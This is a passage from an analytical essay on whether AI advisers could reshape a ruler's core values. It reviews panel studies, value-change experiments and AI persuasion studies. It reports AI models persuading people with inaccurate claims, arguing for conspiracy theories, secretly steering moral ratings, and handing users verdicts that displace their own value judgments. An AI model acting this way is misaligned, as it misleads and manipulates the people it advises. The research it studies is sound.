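They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using answers from people surveyed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no sign of updating for 75 of the questions, about 40%. For most of the others, w was only slightly above 0.5.

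One example is the question of whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first interview and the second. If nobody had really changed their mind, the odd answer out would be as likely to be the first as the second, so about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have kept their new answer in the third interview. In fact 147 did. Only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, therefore seem to have changed their minds for good. The share was below 1% for most questions and never above 5%.

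The settled model failed for some items. People who started going to church or to a bar tended to keep going, and those who changed party or bought a gun mostly stuck with the change. Something outside the person's head, such as new friends or a gun in the house, helps keep each of these changes in place. People also appeared to update their confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, but only because Americans had elected a new president between two interviews, so the question now referred to somebody else.

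Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed gay marriage during those years, as did some leading Republicans, so Americans heard a great deal about the subject, much of it supportive. But attention and a public trend don't always produce lasting change in individuals. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that rise mainly to younger people replacing older ones.

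One of the exceptions comes close to a core value. Survey respondents said whether it is more important for children to obey or to think for themselves, which is roughly the conflict between conformity and self-direction in Schwartz's theory. Some people's answers changed lastingly, although no politician was campaigning on the issue. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may have changed their views. By contrast, any sign of lasting change in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative had disappeared by age 30.

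Vaisey and Kiley soon tested their conclusions again in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), reanalysing the same questions with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. The results favoured settled dispositions in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, objected that four years is a short time. He used panels that ran for up to 36 years, and he allowed for each person to drift slowly in their own direction. By his analysis, 297 of 428 questions showed lasting change. *The malleability of cultural values* also supports active updating, using panels and repeated surveys.

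Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Lersch found an average change of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Edelmann and colleagues asked how much people change, rather than whether they change at all, using 609 questions from seven panels in five countries. They set aside noise and divided the remaining differences between people's answers into those that existed when the panel began and those that arose from lasting change during it. Change accounted for a median of 9% of these differences, and never more than 26% for any question. In the American data, this share was smaller among college graduates for more than four-fifths of the questions.

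Most of these questions are about attitudes, habits or trust in institutions, and very few measure core values. If even attitudes rarely change for good, values presumably change less, as the sceptic needs to assume. However, the method is biased in the sceptic's favour. Noise makes the first and second answers look equally informative even when people are updating, so Kiley and Vaisey's estimates of w will tend to be too close to 0.5.

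### What a high correlation leaves open

If everyone in a group changes by the same amount, rank-order stability stays perfect, but the shift can still reverse some people's priorities. Say five ministers rate security and self-direction out of ten, and a few years later each rates security two points higher and self-direction the same. Their order on security hasn't changed, but any minister who had rated self-direction one point above security now rates security higher.

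| Minister | Security, before | Security, after | Self-direction, both times | Value the minister puts higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 6 | Self-direction both times |
| B | 4 | 6 | 8 | Self-direction both times |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | Self-direction, then security |
| D | 6 | 8 | 7 | Self-direction, then security |
| E | 7 | 9 | 8 | Self-direction, then security |

The two sets of security scores have a correlation of exactly 1, as do the two sets of self-direction scores. A researcher who looked only at rank-order stability would find no change in this cabinet, even though three of its five members have reversed the order of two values. Kiley and Vaisey's test would also miss this because, as they acknowledge, their equation would put a shift that everyone shares into the constant a.

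A correlation of 0.7 also leaves room for a good deal of individual movement. If scores follow a bell curve and contain no measurement noise, about one pair of people in four has swapped rank order. In practice noise accounts for some of the swapping, and nobody can tell how much from the correlation alone.

Several of these studies also compared averages, which can reveal a shift shared across a group. Vecchione and colleagues found that the young adults they studied came to care more about conservation, self-transcendence and power and less about achievement. The Dutch Millennials gave growing weight to security and less to power and stimulation. These changes were gradual and in the directions one would expect as people grow up and settle down, so they don't suggest that outside influence can easily change a population's values. But they do show that the average can move even when the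 correlations are fairly high.

Vecchione and colleagues also found that people who came to care more about one value tended to care more about the values next to it on Schwartz's circle and less about those opposite. An adviser who persuaded a president to care more about security would therefore probably also make her care less about independent thought, even without mentioning it.

### Trying to change values on purpose

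Panel studies track people's values over time without researchers trying to change them. A smaller body of experiments tests the effects of deliberate attempts to do so.

The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach developed the best-known method for changing people's values, self-confrontation, around 1970. He thought that people change their values when they notice that these conflict with their idea of who they are. In his experiments, students ranked a list of values that included freedom and equality. He then showed them that students at their university typically ranked freedom first and equality much lower, and suggested that those students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Students could compare this with their own rankings, and those who disliked what the comparison suggested about them tended to move equality up the list. More than a year later, students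 who had been through the session still ranked equality higher than students who had not, and were more likely to respond to an invitation to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

Rokeach gave the students accurate information about themselves along with an unflattering interpretation, and they came to value equality more without being told to. A technique like this also gets past some of the checks described in the previous section, because it sets one of the listener's own convictions against another. An AI adviser with a record of ten years of a president's decisions would have plenty of material for it. The adviser might remind her that she entered politics to defend ordinary people from the state, and then list the times she had ruled against them.

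Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv designed the half-hour exercise that Rahman and colleagues mention to make people care more about helping others, and published the work in 2014. The exercise relied partly on self-persuasion, with participants writing about why caring for others matters. Besides the effect four weeks later, it made participants more willing to volunteer.

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, drawn from 14 articles found by searching five databases. Some used conscious methods, such as asking participants to think of reasons for a value. Others used less conscious ones, such as showing people words or images associated with a value, or reminding them that they will die. The reviewers concluded that such tasks can change both the average importance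 of values and their order. Rahman and colleagues describe the effects as small to medium, which means a d of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to above 58% to 69% of it.

These effects are several times as large as the 0.07 standard deviations that Lersch found over ten years of ordinary life. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Lersch counted only lasting changes and most experimenters measured values soon after the task. Still, we should be wary of treating the slow change in panel studies as a limit on how fast values can move.

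One possible reason a short exercise can affect core values is that people seldom have to defend them. The psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed in the 1990s that values are like truisms. Nearly everyone agrees that equality, honesty and helpfulness are good, so people have few arguments ready. When Maio and Olson asked participants to list their reasons for holding a value, the participants' ratings of its importance shifted, unless they had received supporting reasons beforehand. A ruler who has spent years debating security may be well prepared on that subject and much less prepared on values that nobody around her has ever questioned.

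The most serious reason to discount the experimental results is that participants may say what they think the researchers want. Somebody who has spent half an hour writing about why kindness matters can guess why the next questionnaire asks about it, and may rate it higher without caring more about it. Most studies in the review compared answers before and after the task, which makes this harder to rule out, and being asked about one's values can itself change later answers. Most participants were also university students, who are at the age when values change most. Finally, experimenters who find no effect are less likely to publish.

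Later follow-ups and tests of behaviour partly answer the first objection, that students were only trying to please Rokeach. A student doing that would have had little reason to keep it up for more than a year, or to answer a letter from a civil rights organisation that seemed unconnected to Rokeach. But most of the experiments in the review lack evidence this strong. I take them to show that a willing person's stated priorities can shift in an hour, and that in a few cases part of the shift lasts for weeks or months. They are much weaker evidence that a person's conduct would change across many areas of life.

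Russo and colleagues call the change that the experiments induced "voluntary value change". Participants agreed to do the exercises and cooperated with them, and nearly all of the exercises encouraged something that participants already thought good. A president who wanted to become a better person might cooperate with her AI adviser in the same way. If she didn't want to change, the adviser would have to influence her values without that cooperation.

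### What stability under ordinary conditions is worth

People in panel studies spent years hearing from relatives, preachers, newspapers and advertisers who tried to persuade them, and hardly any changed their views for good. This is the best reply that sceptics of AI persuasion have to the objection that panels only show how stable values are when nobody tries to change them. By their argument, an AI advising a president would be one more source of persuasion among many.

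The stability of panel members' values is weaker evidence that they resist persuasion if the voices they heard mostly cancelled one another out. A typical voter hears from both parties, and her family may disagree with her pastor. Very few panel members can have experienced anything like an adviser that argued for the same position every morning for ten years and knew which of its earlier arguments had worked. The closest case in the panels is gay rights, where public messages shifted in one direction within a few years. People did change their minds, though only a small share did so lastingly in any two-year period.

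Vaisey and Kiley warn that their results don't prove settled attitudes can't change when circumstances do, and the same caution applies to core values. The evidence supports the sceptic's second premise under ordinary conditions, where most adults, especially after 40, will rank their values in ten years much as they do today. But to rule out AI reshaping rulers' values, the sceptic must also show that the ranking would survive a skilled and persistent attempt to change it. No panel study has tested this, and the closest experiments lasted minutes or hours and used a teacher or a worksheet instead of a trusted adviser.

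## What experiments with persuasive AI have measured

In newer experiments, an AI system replaces the teacher or the worksheet and can respond to whatever the listener says. Most of these experiments measure attitudes, because a researcher can record an attitude with a question or two. The two largest sets, both on political attitudes, had nearly 84,000 participants in total. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs had 2,724, one on moral judgments had 53, and one on value priorities had 200. There is little evidence on core values, which would have to change for a ruler to count as reshaped by AI.

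### AI against trained human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders, with four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 that included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a statement about British policy. A website then connected each participant at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the AI that chatted with the comparison group. Participants did not know whether a person or a machine was writing. After two to ten exchanges, they rated the statement again.

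The researchers recruited groups of increasingly skilled humans and paid them for results. The table shows each group's persuasion effect in points and how much larger the AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Their effect | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
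| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | A week's notice of the topics, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics, eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterward they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

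Averages could have hidden a few people who were more persuasive than the AI. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, with separate estimates for returning debaters before and after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

The AI led because it could write more, and it lost that lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. Normally it wrote a 294-word message in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

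The average shift after one short conversation was about 13 points, which isn't small, so the sceptic's third premise, that measured effects are small and mostly fade, is half wrong about these results. Among participants who at first opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But the debaters had voted for the ten topics they expected to argue best, so an AI would probably move people less on a topic picked at random.

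The setting also differed from a president's office, because participants were paid volunteers who talked briefly to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, and that an AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against someone the listener trusts. A president's oldest friend might therefore be as persuasive as an AI adviser, although after ten years the AI would not be a stranger to her either.

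### Facts, true and false

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when its speed was not limited, and about 12 when it was. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The theory of epistemic vigilance can explain this, since few people know enough about British policy to catch a wrong figure. The AI's lead over the humans was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). A president who has argued about detention for her whole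 career would presumably be harder to persuade with new facts about detention than with new facts about agricultural insurance.

An earlier set of experiments tested why some AI persuaders do better than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people's views 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, in which the persuader presents a position as an expression of the listener's own moral values, did worse than this basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader mostly listens without judging and asks about the other person's experience.

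The most persuasive technique therefore appealed to facts, and a technique that appealed to values did worse. This suggests that many participants changed their attitudes because they had learned something, or thought they had. A voter who wants safe streets can turn against a policing bill after hearing twenty facts about it and still want safe streets just as much. An AI adviser that persuaded a president in this way would leave her better informed, or misinformed if its claims were false. False claims were a real risk, because the methods that made the models in these experiments more persuasive also made them less accurate.

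The sceptic's opponent expects personalised advice to be especially persuasive, but the 2025 experiments support this only slightly. They tested three ways of tailoring a model to its listener. One put the person's initial rating, and their own explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The other two trained models on such explanations together with nine facts about each person, such as age and party. On average these methods added 0.43 points, and none ever added more than one point. This shows that personalisation based on a little information adds little. The experiments did not test personalisation based on what an adviser would learn about a president over ten years of daily conversation, which is far more than nine facts and a paragraph.

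Conversation helped much more. Talking with a model moved people 41% to 52% further than reading a 200-word message it wrote. The model could answer objections as they came up, which is a kind of personalisation too, but it also had time to say more.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only modestly. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's basic training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be equal in scale, but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a model drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This added 2.3 points for open-source models and made a very small one as persuasive as a leading commercial system. Whoever controls a ruler's AI adviser could therefore make it more persuasive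 without owning the largest model, though they would have to do so deliberately, and someone inspecting the system might find out.

### What remains after a month and after ten

Participants who spoke to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments answered the same questions again a month later, and between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. After the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, in most cases about 10 months, before asking 2,782 people to rate the same statements again. Only 14% of the AI's effect remained, or 1.9 points (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared.

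The AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans', though the researchers had some reason to expect it would. Its long, quick messages left people little time to think of counterarguments, and attitudes formed without much thought tend not to last as long. What remained of the effect after ten months is also hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because few people would remember by then which answer had seemed welcome.

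The two follow-ups used different models and topics, so they can only be compared roughly. An effect that lost 60% of its size every month would shrink to about 0.01% of its original size after ten months, but 14% remained, which suggests that most of the fading happens early and the rest happens slowly. This pattern resembles the settled dispositions model, in which arguments temporarily push people's answers away from a fixed tendency. But a small part of each push seems to last, as it did for the few panel members who changed their minds for good.

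The effect on behaviour did not last as long. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm and the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who spoke to the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who spoke to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of either conversation.

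Fading limits how far one conversation can change a person, but it doesn't undo decisions made in the meantime. If a ruler signs a treaty on the day of the conversation, the treaty is still signed, whatever she thinks ten months later. After these experiments, hardly anyone repeated the argument to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work whether daily conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

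### Conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could change 2,724 Americans' beliefs about conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as whether the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and rated how likely it was to be true. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. The first of three experiments used a version of the model without its safeguards, the second used the ordinary version, and the third used the ordinary version with an instruction to use only accurate arguments.

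| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Belief rose by 13.7 points | Belief fell by 12.1 points |
| Ordinary | Belief rose by 11.9 points | Belief fell by 12.9 points |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | Belief rose by 4.8 points | Belief fell by 11.2 points |

The AI was no more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than when arguing for them until the researchers told it to be truthful. Even then, it could raise belief in the theories slightly by choosing true but misleading facts and leaving out their context. Compared with participants who talked to the AI arguing against conspiracies, those who talked to the AI arguing for them rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more cooperative, and their trust in AI grew more. They already half believed the theories, so the AI may have felt like an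 ally.

The averages hide large differences between people. In the first experiment, 8% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy moved at least 40 points towards it, and 16% of those who heard the case against moved at least 40 points away. For a single ruler, the chance of being in the 8% matters as much as the average shift.

These beliefs were easy to correct. After the conversation, the researchers told participants in the first experiment that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation refuted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This supports the assumption that accurate information can restore the earlier judgment of a ruler misinformed by AI. But the correction came within minutes, from a researcher who knew which claims were false. A president whose AI had misled her about the bombers for three years might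 have nobody who could identify the false claims, and would have made many other decisions in the meantime.

Participants had also picked theories about which they were undecided, and the researchers kept only participants whose first rating was between 25 and 75, which made it easy for ratings to move in either direction. These results don't show that an AI could talk someone out of a conviction, and most people hold their core values more firmly than a theory about the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

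### Moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on moral judgments, which seem closer to core values than opinions about policy do. The participants were 53 young adults, with an average age of 23, recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each of them read eight short scenes of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like himself. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

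After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the four control scenes, a different chatbot talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the scenes once more.

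| Scenes | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot pushed them, and the shift lasted. That would be remarkable if persuasion alone had caused it, because in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments more than half of the change in political attitudes disappeared within a month.

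The design creates another possible explanation, regression to the mean. Ratings that are unusually high on one occasion tend to be lower on the next, and unusually low ones tend to be higher. Suppose a student thinks that promoting a relative deserves about a 6, but gives it an 8 on the day of the experiment because her boss has just annoyed her. Two weeks later the annoyance has passed and she gives it a 6, whatever anyone has said to her. Since the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression to the mean would look exactly like successful persuasion.

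The steady average in the control scenes does not rule this out, because those scenes mixed high first ratings with low ones. If the high ones fell and the low ones rose, the average would hardly change. The researchers' overall index of persuasion has the same weakness, because it counts every move towards the middle as a success in the scenes the chatbot argued about, but lets upward and downward moves cancel out in the control scenes.

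Teng and colleagues addressed this problem in a supplement. They split the control scenes into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compared each group with the scenes that the chatbot had pushed in the corresponding direction. Between the first rating and the one just after the chat, scores changed for the persuaded scenes but not for the matching control scenes, which is good evidence of an immediate effect.

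Their check on the lasting effect is weaker because it starts from the rating just after the chat instead of the first rating. Over the following two weeks, control scenes with high first ratings fell significantly, while the scenes that the chatbot had already pushed down stayed where they were. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the same result means that the gap between the two groups narrowed. Measuring how much of the chatbot's effect survived would require comparing the whole change from the first rating to the last in both groups, and the supplement does not include that comparison. Some effect may well have lasted two weeks, but we can't tell from the experiment how large it was.

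A rating of one manager's conduct is an attitude towards one act, so even a lasting change in such ratings would not be a change in core values. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency by raising matters such as the pressures on the person, missing information and whether the harm could be undone. Someone who hears that the manager may have been under pressure from the owner can reasonably judge him less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. Many of the same people also became stricter about some scenes and more lenient about others, which we would not expect if the chatbot had changed the standards they applied to every scene.

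The punishment ratings support the same conclusion. Two weeks after the chats, an overall index showed no detectable difference in punishment between the scenes the chatbot had argued about and the control scenes. When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants judged the act less immoral but did not significantly reduce the punishment. A change in values should also affect related judgments, but the shift in moral judgments had little detectable effect on punishment.

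### Value priorities

Rahman and colleagues came closer to measuring core values, because their participants answered Schwartz's questionnaire after each of the three dilemmas. The researchers divided its 57 portraits into three sets so that nobody saw the same one twice. In each dilemma, a person's own interests conflicted with other people's. In one, somebody had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. In another, a young man who cared for his disabled sibling and paid half the family's rent had just signed a lease two hours away.

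The main measure was personal focus, the weight a participant gave to openness to change and self-enhancement compared with conservation and self-transcendence. Talking to an AI raised it by the 0.31 to 0.43 points mentioned earlier (a d of 0.37 to 0.51), and nearly all of the change came from self-enhancement, the group that contains achievement and power. Participants gave more weight to getting ahead but did not report caring less about others, so concern for others fell only in relative terms.

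ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's priorities in nearly the same direction, although nobody had instructed them to. Rahman and colleagues connect this to evidence that commercial AI systems tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies. If they are right, a president who consulted a second AI to check the first might get the same slant from both. Her impression of an AI wouldn't help her much in judging its influence on her, since participants' ratings of the AI's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not predict whose priorities shifted.

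The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, because both groups moved. The people who had talked to an AI moved only about halfway back to their starting point. The people who had read the fixed text themselves drifted slowly towards personal focus, and this drift accounts for about a third of the narrowing. With 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it might have missed a small leftover effect. But it found no sign that the conversations lastingly changed anyone's value hierarchy.

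The temporary shift was about as large as the effects of exercises that researchers had designed to change values, even though the AI was not trying to produce it. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so part of the shift may have come from the extra time spent thinking. If a president discusses a pardon or a troop deployment with an AI and decides within the hour, a temporary tilt towards power and achievement could affect the decision. The tilt would be a shift in her active value priorities, like the one the letters from the detainees' children produced.

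These experiments justify confidence about how AI affects attitudes, but very little about how it affects core values. Conversations with AI change what people think about policies and facts more than conversations with skilled humans do, though most of the change in attitudes fades within months. The only experiment with a values questionnaire used an AI that had no persuasive aim, in conversations about other people's problems that lasted at most ten minutes. None of the experiments had an AI try to change anyone's core values and then measured the result weeks later. A 28-day trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), had participants talk to ChatGPT every day, but measured whether they would turn to an AI or a human for support.

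If 86% of a change in attitude disappears, an even larger share of a change in values may disappear, since values are more stable than attitudes to begin with. However, attitudes in these experiments faded after the conversation had ended and people had gone back to their usual sources of information. A ruler who consults the AI every morning has it as one of those usual sources, so a change in the ruler's values might not fade in the same way.

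### Handing value judgments to an AI

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the people Sharma and colleagues studied had chosen to use the AI as an adviser. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so that they did not have to read private messages. One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers users who hand moral judgments to the AI, so that its values could override their own. In mild cases the user occasionally asks for the AI's view on a question of values but keeps the final say. In severe cases the user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI, for example by telling it that they trust nobody else's ethical guidance.

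Severe cases are rare, at roughly one conversation in 2,100 according to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations would still have about 48,000 severe cases a day. Mild cases are much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 for each of the three kinds of distortion the researchers looked for. The other two kinds are distorted beliefs and handing over actions to the AI.

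The rate depends heavily on the subject. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and personal life, about 5% of those about society and culture, and fewer than 1% of those about software. A ruler who used AI only to summarise budget tables would be at low risk, but one who asks it whether she is doing the job well, or how to think about a quarrel in her cabinet, is having the kind of conversation in which people most often hand over their judgment.

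In the moderate and severe cases, users mostly asked Claude to judge other people, such as who was right in a dispute or whether a partner was manipulative, and then whether they themselves had behaved well. In many cases Claude gave a definite verdict when it could have asked what mattered to them, and users rarely argued. This pattern usually stayed steady during a conversation, while conversations that distorted a user's beliefs tended to escalate as the user built new claims on each confirmation from the AI.

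Users seem to like these exchanges. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting value judgments had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those with the same potential for distorting beliefs or actions. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that returned the question to them. Still, a developer who trained a model mainly on such ratings might teach it to give verdicts. The researchers also tested one of the scoring models used in Claude's training, which was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour by much.

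Some users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, often because they said that they regretted it, and they rated those conversations lower than average. Users who had apparently come to believe something false rated their conversations higher than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect the changes that people are least likely to notice themselves.

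In the December sample, the researchers found no confirmed case of a user whose value judgments had been distorted. They do not treat this as evidence that it never happens, because they could identify a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. The data also do not link a user's conversations over time. If someone had asked Claude for a verdict on every quarrel of the past year, the researchers could not tell whether that person now ranked loyalty or fairness differently.

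## What years of influence by trusted people and institutions have done

No researcher has yet followed people with an AI adviser for years to see whether their values changed. Researchers have followed psychotherapy patients, college students, television viewers and working men, some of them for decades. Some of these people changed lastingly, while others returned to their old opinions within weeks. To apply these findings to AI advisers, we need to know how much of the influence came from what people heard and how much came from new friends, rewards or daily tasks. An AI can supply arguments at any hour, but it has fewer ways to supply friends, rewards or daily tasks.

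### Patients and their therapists

Psychotherapy is the closest human parallel to the president's mornings with her AI adviser. Both involve private, personal conversations that go on for months or years and depend on trust. A patient who sees a therapist once a week for a year talks with them for about 40 hours. A president who talked to an AI for twenty minutes every morning would reach that total in about four months.

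Therapists usually try not to impose their values on patients, but values still affect the treatment. According to *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, values influence how a therapist assesses a patient, what goals the two set and how they think about change.

In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal published a study of 12 patients who had answered questions about moral matters, including sex and authority, before and after therapy. Patients who improved tended to move towards their therapists' moral views, and those who did not improve tended to move away. Later researchers also found patients' values moving towards their therapists', though not in every study. *Developing Value-Orientations in Family Therapy Trainees* cites work linking symptoms such as depression with how responsive patients are to their therapists' values.

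Twelve patients is a very small sample, and the therapists may not have caused all the movement. T. A. Kelly, who reviewed this research in 1990, found that convergence went with improvement mainly when the therapist judged the improvement. Therapists may well think a patient who has come to sound like them is getting better.

Researchers can also retest only the patients they can still reach. If patients who dislike their therapist's outlook tend to leave early, those who remain will show more convergence than patients in general would.

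Recovery can change how people answer a values questionnaire. Studies often find that depressed people give less weight to openness to change, although the links between values and mental health vary considerably between countries. A patient whose depression lifts may start to care more about independence and novelty, regardless of her therapist's views. If therapists generally value independence, she will seem to have adopted her therapist's values. A fair test would check whether her values ended up closer to her own therapist's than to those of therapists she had never met.

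Politeness is harder to rule out. After a year of sessions, a patient has a good idea which answers her therapist would like, and she may be grateful enough to give them, particularly if she expects the therapist to see them. Rokeach's follow-up of his students included evidence of their later conduct, but little of the research on therapy does this for patients.

Two people can also become more alike because both of them change. *Patient-Therapist Expectancy Convergence and Outcome in Naturalistic Psychotherapy* (Gaines, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) draws on research showing that partners in close relationships commonly become more similar in their experiences and beliefs. The paper itself studies what patients and therapists expect from treatment, a narrower subject than values. But the same caution applies to a president and an AI that adapts to its user. If the two agree more after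 ten years, the AI may have changed more than the president.

Some patients probably take on some of their therapists' values. The research doesn't establish how many do, or whether they keep them for years afterwards. Patients also come to therapy wanting to change something about themselves, while most rulers presumably don't want that from their briefings.

### Fifty years after Bennington

Theodore Newcomb, a social psychologist at Bennington College in Vermont, began measuring students' political attitudes in 1935. Bennington was a new women's college, and most of its students came from wealthy, conservative families. Many of the teachers supported the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of public spending and regulation. When Newcomb asked the students whom they preferred in the 1936 presidential election, their answers depended heavily on how long they had been at the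 college.

| Year at college | Republican (Landon) | Democrat (Roosevelt) | Socialist or Communist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Second | 43% | 43% | 15% |
| Third and fourth | 15% | 54% | 30% |

The table compares different students, so part of the gap could reflect who enrolled in which year. But Newcomb also tested the same women repeatedly, and many of them moved to the left. Students from similar families at two other colleges changed much less.

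The teachers' arguments explain only part of this. The most admired students tended to be liberal, so a newcomer who wanted friends and standing had a reason to adopt liberal views. Women who kept their conservative opinions often had unusually close ties to their parents or stayed within a small group of friends.

Newcomb questioned the women again about 25 and 50 years later, the second time with Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen. In their plan for the last round, listed in the grant database Grantome, the researchers expected to reach about 400 of the women by telephone and compare their answers with those from the 1930s and 1960s. In the 1984 presidential election the women favoured the Democrat by about three to one, while other college-educated women of about their age favoured the Republican by a similar margin.

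The Bennington follow-up covered a longer period than most rulers spend in power, but it doesn't settle whether a few years among particular people can change someone for good. Newcomb found that women who had stayed liberal had often married liberal men and made liberal friends, which he thought gave them little reason to change back. College may have changed the women, and their marriages may have preserved the change. Some of them may also have become liberal anyway, since students weren't randomly assigned to Bennington, and families who chose an experimental college may have been more open to new ideas than their votes suggested.

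Newcomb measured opinions about public affairs, which aren't core values. Like the Italian voters, some Bennington students may have changed their politics but kept their basic values. Still, it is hard to believe that women could differ from their peers on politics for fifty years without also differing in what they cared about most.

The participants' age is the main reason not to apply the result directly to a president. They were about 18 when they arrived, and values keep changing until about 40. A head of government is usually older than that and has already spent decades choosing her friends and her party.

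### A textbook and its pupils

Students at Bennington encountered the arguments and the company at the same time, so their effects are hard to tell apart. A school reform in China comes closer to separating them. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new politics textbooks for the last three years of school, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' outlook. Each province switched in a single year, so pupils who started that September read entirely different books from those who had started a year earlier. The reform also rewrote the textbooks in other subjects, but students described much the same teaching methods before and after the change.

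Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students who had started the last stage of school between 2006 and 2009. They compared neighbouring year groups within each province, and used provinces that had not switched to the new textbooks to account for nationwide changes. Students who had read the new textbooks trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The attitudes that changed moved by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the group to above 54% to 58% of it.

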